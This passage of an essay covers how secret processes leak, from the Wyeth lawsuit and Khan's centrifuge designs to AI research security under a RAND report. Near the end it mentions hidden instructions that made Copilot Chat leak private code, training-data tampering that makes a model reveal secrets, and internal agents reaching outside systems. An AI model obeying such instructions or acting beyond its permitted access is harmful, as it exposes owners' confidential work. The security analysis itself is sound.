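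Natural Biologics said it had developed the process from Wyeth's expired patents, scientific papers and the Brandon plant's waste records, which listed the chemicals the plant used and their volumes. It also argued that Wyeth had been careless. Visitors had toured the plant without signing confidentiality agreements, Wyeth had left process documents on the factory floor without marking them secret, and two newsletters had named chemicals used in the extraction. The law does not require perfect secrecy, and the courts decided that Wyeth's staff training, document controls and restrictions on access were still reasonable.

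There was no direct evidence that the chemist had handed over the process. The trial court inferred that Natural Biologics had obtained it improperly, because the two processes were so similar, Saveraid had hidden the conversations, and the company had no credible record of developing its own process. Faegre & Benson, the law firm that represented Wyeth, says the decisive evidence was a single phone call that its lawyers found in partly blacked-out phone records.

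In 2003 the court permanently banned Natural Biologics from using what it had learned, and the appeal court upheld the ban in 2005. Wyeth therefore kept its monopoly even though the process had leaked. It might have lost it if the former employee had been more discreet, or if the competitor had been in a country that ignored American courts.

### The gas centrifuge

Nuclear power stations need enriched uranium, which has a higher proportion of uranium-235 than natural uranium. A gas centrifuge produces it by spinning a uranium gas at very high speed, so that the slightly heavier uranium-238 moves outwards and can be separated from the uranium-235. A power company that buys the enriched uranium learns almost nothing about the machine. The Soviet Union sold enriched uranium to Western power companies from the 1970s, but didn't publicly confirm that it used centrifuges until the late 1980s.

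Engineers carried the design across borders twice. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian, helped develop it as a prisoner in the Soviet Union after the Second World War. The Soviet authorities kept his notes when they let him go in 1956, but he rebuilt the machine from memory in the United States.

The second engineer was Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. In 1972 he took a job in Amsterdam at FDO, a subcontractor that worked on centrifuges for Urenco. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany had set up Urenco to enrich uranium and had classified the centrifuge design, but security at FDO was lax. Khan visited the enrichment plant at Almelo and, in late 1974, spent 16 days there translating German documents about a newer centrifuge. He returned to Pakistan in December 1975 with designs and a list of the companies that supplied the parts. Pakistan was enriching uranium by 1978 and tested nuclear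 weapons in 1998.

The list of suppliers was valuable because Pakistan couldn't make many of the parts itself. Khan's network bought them from European companies, some of which also supplied Urenco. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983 of attempting to obtain secret information, but an appeal court overturned the verdict on procedural grounds. By then a conviction could have made little difference to Pakistan's programme.

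### The secrets nobody wrote about

These cases suggest that secret processes leak mostly through the people who work with them, including former employees and contractors. But the cases are not a fair sample. We know about Bessemer's factory because he wrote his memoirs, about Saveraid's phone call because Wyeth sued, and about Khan because Pakistan built a bomb. A company that keeps a process secret until it becomes obsolete has little reason to tell anyone the process existed, so histories of industrial secrets probably exaggerate how often they get out.

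The four cases may also exaggerate the role of people compared with products, because bribery and theft can lead to a trial or a book, whereas buying a product and analysing it is legal and rarely leads to either. All four also involve products that reveal unusually little, so we can't infer from them how common such products are.

Famous secrets probably last longer than ordinary ones. Mansfield surveyed 100 American firms for a 1985 paper, and they said the details of a new product or process generally reached competitors within about a year.

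### Why AI insights travel so easily

For the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked 20 security and AI experts how an outsider might obtain a developer's algorithmic insights. Such insights are harder to guard than model weights because the same insight, such as a training technique, may be in a program, a slide presentation, a chat message and the memories of several researchers.

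An insight can also be very short. Experts at the RAND workshop thought that an overheard phone call or a casual conversation at a party could give away something as important as the attention mechanism, the central idea in the transformer, the design behind most language models. Weights are much larger, and those of the trillion-weight model discussed earlier would take up 8 trillion bits, or one terabyte. Copying them at 100 megabits per second would take about 22 hours. If the owner limited all traffic leaving its servers to 1 megabit per second, copying would take about three months. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had introduced limits of this kind, but they don't protect half a page of pseudocode that an employee can remember.

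A thief with the means to build future models can use a stolen insight to improve many of them, while stolen weights provide only one model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, two years' worth of insights could let a competitor match a model's performance using one-eighth of the computing it would otherwise need.

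The report lists 44 methods of attack. Thirty-eight come from an earlier RAND report on protecting weights, and include exploiting software flaws, bribing staff and stealing equipment. The other six are specific to insights:

- learning from former employees
- drawing information out of someone in an apparently innocent conversation
- watching or listening from outside the building
- hiding cameras or microphones inside it
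- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- tampering with training data so that a model later reveals secrets

Experts rated human intelligence attacks, which work by influencing people, as highly feasible for all five levels of attacker in the report. The weakest attacker is roughly an amateur with a few days and $1,000, who can't place a spy in a company but can start a conversation with a researcher at a conference. The ratings are judgements of feasibility, not counts of real leaks. Three of the 20 experts specialised in such attacks and only one in AI research, which may have affected their ratings.

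### What better security costs

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of security, each designed to stop a stronger attacker. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Examples of added measures | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and $1,000 | Software that detects intrusions; private test versions of AI models | Very little |
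| 2 | A professional with a few weeks and $10,000 | Sharing sensitive work only with teams that need it; exit procedures for departing staff | Little |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or a disgruntled employee | Formal compartments; monitoring of staff behaviour; no personal devices for AI research | Noticeable limits on how people work |
| 4 | A state-backed team of 100 with a year and $10 million | Isolated networks; travel restrictions; rules on reporting personal relationships | The company has to reorganise how it works |
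| 5 | A top-priority state operation with 1,000 people, several years and $1 billion | Government-style vetting; no remote work on protected insights; living quarters on site | Security takes priority over convenience, and secure buildings may take years |

A compartment is a part of the company's secrets that only certain people may see. Bessemer did something similar when he gave each engineer only some of the parts to make. But his engineers could make an axle without understanding the machine, whereas AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. Someone working on training data, for example, may need to know what the team designing the model has changed. At the fifth level, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, so the company would miss some discoveries in order to protect the ones it has.

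The experts largely agreed on the basic measures at the first two levels. They also agreed that the strictest measures would be expensive, but disagreed about whether the extra security would be worth it. Some computer security specialists doubted the value of soundproof rooms and shielded buildings, while most experts with intelligence backgrounds thought they were essential against a determined state.

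The owner of a leading research AI therefore can't simply choose the highest level. If the restrictions slow its research by a third, they may shrink its lead more than a leak would. A sole owner several years ahead could tolerate the delay better than a company whose competitors are four months behind.

### Staff, mistakes and contractors

AI researchers often move between competing companies. In 2026 John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on AlphaFold, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic. Nothing suggests that he revealed confidential information, and a scientist like him is valuable to a new employer without doing so. But researchers can't choose to forget which approaches failed at their last job. In the earlier example, ruling out five of the ten possible approaches was worth $2.5 billion to a company that already knew one of them would work. A researcher could provide some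 of that benefit just by showing no enthusiasm for an approach they had seen fail.

California, where several leading AI developers are based, generally doesn't enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. Employers can still enforce confidentiality agreements, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that former employees may not realise that something they know is a secret. Deliberate copying is easier to prosecute. They cite a 2025 indictment in which American prosecutors accused an employee of a large technology company of uploading its technical information before he left to start his own.

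Companies also publish secrets by mistake. In March 2026 Anthropic included about half a million lines of readable source code for Claude Code, its programming assistant, in a public software package. Competitors could see how Anthropic manages the model's tools and instructions, but not the model's weights or how Anthropic had trained it. Anthropic sold access to Claude Code, so it had to send software to customers. An owner that sold only drugs would have fewer chances to make this mistake, though it could still leave a private document on a public server.

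An owner that uses its AI only in-house would probably have to show more to contractors than to customers. A chip designer without its own factory sends its complete layout to an outside one. A drug company often pays other laboratories to make and test its candidate molecules, so those laboratories see the failures as well as the eventual drug.

Suppose the owner's AI designs 200 molecules, sends them to a laboratory, studies the results and designs 200 more. After ten rounds, the laboratory has 2,000 molecules, the test results for each, and a record of how the AI changed its designs in response. A competitor could train its own model on that data, which would be much better evidence of how the AI searches than the one molecule that reaches a pharmacy. The data still wouldn't include the AI's weights or training methods.

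The owner could divide the work among several laboratories, as Bessemer divided his orders among four cities, or mix in decoy molecules. Both would add cost, and results from different laboratories can be harder to compare. The owner could also build its own laboratory, as Anthropic has done. The people there could leak the work, but they would be the owner's employees, under its security rules.

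AI systems can leak information too. A programming assistant that can read a company's entire codebase may reveal code to an employee who isn't allowed to see it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a 2025 demonstration in which researchers used hidden instructions to make GitHub's Copilot Chat leak code from private projects. AI agents that companies have run internally have also reached outside systems, so an agent could leak secrets without any employee intending it.

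### Does automated research leave fewer people to leak?

An owner might hope to avoid most of these problems by having AI do the research. Bessemer's machines replaced dozens of workers whom a competitor could have bribed. If a research AI replaced most of a company's scientists, far fewer people would need to know the company's methods.

The effect could be large. Suppose each person who knows a secret has the same small chance, p, of leaking it in a given year, and that the leaks are independent. With n people, the chance of at least one leak in a year is:

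1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each person who knows the method has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year, a company with 1,000 such people has a 63% chance of a leak each year. With 50 people, the chance is about 5%. The people who remain might also understand less of what the AI does. If the AI invents a training technique that nobody has studied, an employee can't explain it to a competitor, although someone with access to the files could copy it.

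But p probably wouldn't stay the same. A competitor with a million dollars to spend on bribes could offer $1,000 to each of 1,000 researchers, or $20,000 to each of 50. Intelligence agencies could also study each of the 50 more closely. If these efforts raised p from 0.1% to 2%, the chance of a leak among 50 people would be 64%, about as high as it was with 1,000. That would be a twentyfold increase in p, and the owner could partly prevent it by paying the remaining staff very well and vetting them carefully, as Bessemer did by hiring relatives. Automation probably still reduces the number of leaks, but by less than the cut in staff would if p stayed the same.

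Each leak could also do more damage. In a company with 1,000 researchers, most people know one area well and the rest only roughly. If 50 people direct all the research, each has to understand much more of it. Suppose the average researcher used to know 2% of the company's secrets and the average director now knows 40%. With p still at 0.1%, the company would expect one-twentieth as many leaks, but each would reveal 20 times as much, so the expected loss would be the same. The real numbers could be better or worse.

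Automation also puts researchers out of work. They may take what they know to competitors, and some will be angry. This would be a problem mainly in the first few years, because their knowledge would go out of date as research advanced, which automation might speed up.

Using the AI would also put more know-how in writing. Human researchers leave much of what they learn from failed experiments unwritten. An AI agent running the same experiments produces notes, programs and logs, and the owner has good reason to keep them so that other agents can learn from them. Locking these records on a few servers is easier than controlling what 1,000 people say, but someone who broke into the servers could take years of experience at once, in searchable form.

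Compartments would become harder to maintain for a similar reason. An AI that does all the company's research needs access to all the company's secrets, so an outsider who gained control of it could ask about any of them. The company could give separate copies of the AI access to separate compartments, but then no copy could combine findings from every part of the company, which is one of the main advantages of an AI researcher.

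The most serious risk is theft of the weights. If a company depends on human researchers, a thief who takes the weights gets a model but not the team that can build the next one. If the model does most of the research, the thief also gets much of the ability to do that research and can use the model to build a successor. Studying the weights may also reveal some of the techniques used to produce them. The thief would still need a great deal of computing power, and might lack the owner's data and the software that coordinates its agents. A large company or a government could supply much of this, but a small criminal group probably couldn't.

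Automation therefore makes small leaks less likely, but it puts more of the owner's advantage in files that someone could steal in one operation. Those files are easier to guard than the memories of 1,000 people, because the owner can keep them in a few buildings and limit how fast data leaves. But a research AI far ahead of all others would be an obvious target for the most capable governments, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues claim only that their fifth level could plausibly stop most of such a government's top-priority operations.
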